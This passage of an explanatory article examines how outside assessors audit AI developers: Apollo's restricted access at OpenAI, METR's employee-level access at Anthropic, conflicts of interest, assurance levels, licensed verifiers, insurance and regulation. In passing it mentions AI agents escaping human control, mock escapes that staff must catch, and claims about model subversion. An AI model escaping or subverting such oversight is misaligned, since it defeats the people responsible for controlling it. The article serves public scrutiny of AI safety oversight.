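thezvi considers all four good choices but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. California's suit turns largely on that question. An assessor could find that a training run produced a well-behaved model and never learn that staff had ignored an alert about another one.

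### Interviews, redactions and OpenAI's reply

In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which of its employees the team may interview, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessor Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

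Such a list can hide a problem even if nobody intends it to. Suppose three of 200 engineers know about a fault, and the company, unaware of the fault, approves 20 of the 200 for interviews. There is a 73% chance that none of the three is on the list. In July, the leaders who responded to an alert did not know what another team had seen in May, so a list they drew up might have left out the people an assessor needed.

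Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because employees can be wrong or repeat a rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but not how serious it is.

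OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, from Apollo's two public reports, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The two kinds of request may be hard to tell apart, since a description of how an agent escaped may both embarrass the company and help an attacker. Publishing a failure rate would reveal much less than publishing the method, as with airport screening.

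Critics mainly complain that the assessors had nothing like an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what staff tell one another. She also said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees properly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

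Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. The three may judge OpenAI harshly because it fired them, but they also had unusually direct knowledge of how it treated outsiders. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor.

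OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for assessors who work inside a company and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to the most important tools and models for assessing key safety claims.

Some caution about access is understandable, because METR also works inside Anthropic, a direct competitor, and the companies worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals. But Altman made his promise without these exceptions, and an employee who could not read Slack and needed approval to talk to colleagues could hardly do the job.

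### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic came closer to its own pledge. On October 15 it announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, so the two arrangements differ mainly in their terms:

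| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about subversion | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Access | Selected models, data and monitoring records | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams |
| Staff | A list of approved people, with requests for others | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Off limits | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
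| Redactions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the content |

The most important difference is that METR can report on Anthropic's practices, so it could in principle find that the company broke one of its own rules. Anthropic also names the categories of information it withholds, which makes it easier to notice if the company withholds anything else. Model architecture is a significant exclusion because it can affect how easily people can understand and monitor a model.

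Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission to publish. Readers told that outsiders have examined Anthropic therefore need to know which tier those outsiders were in. METR has promised that its report will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

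Anthropic compares its programme to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The day-to-day work may be similar, but bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic invited METR, and no law would prevent the company from ending the arrangement after a damaging report.

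### Who pays the assessor

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to operate.

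METR still depends on developers for access. The next company may refuse access to an assessor that has published a harsh report, or offer it worse terms. METR has some protection because it also evaluates released models without the developer's involvement, but nobody can study a company's internal incidents that way.

Other assessors have commercial interests. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, and advertises Watcher, its tool for monitoring AI agents. Apollo could gain sales if it found that a developer's own monitoring was poor, or lose a potential customer if its report was too critical. Its rules bar staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest, such as shares, but do not cover Apollo's own interest in selling Watcher.

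Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is harder to defend as independent. The two companies are working on an agreement under which Faculty would test Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. Even if Faculty's technical work is excellent, it would be judging its parent company's partner in a joint project, and it might end up testing safeguards that Accenture had helped to build.

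### AI Assurance Levels

An "independent assessment" can mean anything from reading a company's documents for a week to working inside it for years. In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers could tell how much an audit had checked. AAL-1 covers audits of a system over a limited period, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. From each level to the next, auditors depend less on what the company chooses to show and tell them.

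An audit at the lowest level can catch honest mistakes and contradictions. If a company says that it monitors every training run and its records show an unmonitored run, a competent auditor may notice. But Audi deceived California's regulator with a single presentation, and a company can also prepare for a visit and change its practices after the auditor leaves.

More access helps only if auditors can find evidence that the company didn't select. Suppose an auditor asks for the monitoring records of 59 training runs and receives all 59. The company may have chosen runs that had records. If the auditor instead draws 59 runs at random from the bills for computing time and finds a monitoring record for each one, the auditor can use the formula for clean tests to rule out gaps in more than 5% of the billed runs. A dishonest company would then have to falsify its bills or its monitoring records,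 which is much harder than leaving something out.

At the highest level, auditors would have to assume that the company might falsify those as well. They would need to collect their own records directly from the computers, and to keep collecting them, because a company could otherwise behave well only during the audit. Few buyers of AI need that much proof, but a government might if it wanted to verify a rival country's promise about AI.

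The paper that introduced the scale found that even the best AI assessments at the start of 2026 lacked features standard in older industries. OpenAI's November agreements are temporary and allow the company to approve people and withhold evidence, so they belong near the bottom of the scale. METR's position at Anthropic is probably higher, since its staff can investigate on their own. But an arrangement where the developer controls the computers and decides who gets access could not reliably expose a determined deception.

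### Licensed verification bodies

All these assessors work by agreement with the developer. One proposal would give them a legal role as independent verification organisations. The government would decide which outcomes developers must achieve, such as a maximum failure rate, and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. These organisations would choose the tests and update them as models change. Officials would supervise them and could withdraw the licence of any that certified unsafe products.

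Supporters see this as a way to combine public goals with private expertise. Governments struggle to hire people who can test the newest models. A law that prescribes particular tests may also be out of date within months, whereas a law that requires an outcome can stay the same while the tests improve.

The idea works well for abusive pictures. Suppose the government requires an image generator to refuse more than 99% of requests to sexualise a photograph of someone without their consent. A licensed body could recruit volunteers, photograph them and write new requests. If the generator refused all of 299 varied requests, the result would support the claim that it meets the requirement for requests of those kinds. If it complied once, the body would need 473 requests in total to support the same claim. Grok, as Reuters tested it in January, would almost certainly have failed within the first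 few requests. The body could add harmless requests to measure false refusals. A second body could repeat the test with other volunteers, which would soon reveal whether the first had been lax.

Suppose the government requires that a developer's agents have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of escaping human control and causing a disaster. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster. Ten developers would need 3,000 years each, even if their models never changed, so no verification body can measure this outcome, however skilled or honest it is.

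The government could instead require something measurable, such as the share of mock escapes that a developer's staff detect and stop, which would be much better than a general promise. But someone would still have to argue that a developer who meets this target is unlikely to cause a disaster, and two competent assessors could disagree in good faith about that argument. The government would then have left the hardest judgement to private assessment firms, which is a problem if developers can choose among them.

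### Developers choosing their own referees

The usual objection to verification bodies is that developers would pick lenient ones. This can happen without corruption. Suppose there are five licensed bodies, and each would wrongly pass an unsafe product 10% of the time. If the government assigns one at random, the product has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer can try each in turn until one passes it, and the bodies' errors are independent, the chance is 41%. Lenient bodies would also attract more customers, which gives strict ones a reason to lower their standards.

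California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. A certificate would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would therefore have had a strong financial reason to get one, and a person harmed by a wrongly certified product could have found it harder to win compensation.

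Supporters can reply that the government would revoke the licence of a body that passed unsafe products. This threat is credible where officials can repeat the test, as they could with tests for abusive images, but weak where the failure is a rare disaster, because officials might not learn that the body was too lenient until the disaster happens.

Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer would help more. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. Auditors then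 reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It also concerned an outcome that a second auditor could measure again the next day.

### Compulsory insurance

Another answer is to require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. A verification body collects its fee whether or not its verdict is right, but an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. The insurer therefore has a reason to demand tests, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst of them. Insurers could also hire the assessors, so that developers no longer chose their own.

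Insurers should be able to compare AI developers when losses are common. Swiss Re was able to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because ordinary crashes produce many insurance claims. If AI agents regularly delete customers' files or leak their data, insurers will soon learn which developers are the most careful.

Insurance is a much weaker check on the risk of a disaster that has never happened. With no past claims to learn from, an insurer must rely on the same disputed arguments as everybody else. It also can't pay for unlimited damage. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the expected payment is $1 million. A premium based on that payment would reflect a hundredth of the expected damage, and the insurer would have little reason to care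 about the rest.

Defenders can point to nuclear power, where US law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of larger accidents through an industry fund. This gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. But the law also limits the industry's total liability, and nuclear plants have government inspectors as well as insurers.

### What the rules require

In the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the company's response. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its compliance with the accord.

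Finding out whether controls work should require outcome tests. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or what makes them independent. One developer could ask experts to attack its safeguards for months while another paid a consultancy to read its policies, and both could claim to have met the commitment. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships, explain their methods and submit to outside review.

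California's AB 1405, a bill proposed in 2025, also aims to set standards for assessors. It would have AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Such a register could help customers avoid an auditor with a history of false reports. The bill would not require any developer to have an audit or pass an outcome test.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document the results. The law therefore requires outcome tests, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

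The Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The office can appoint independent experts of its own choosing and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public may see only part of the findings.
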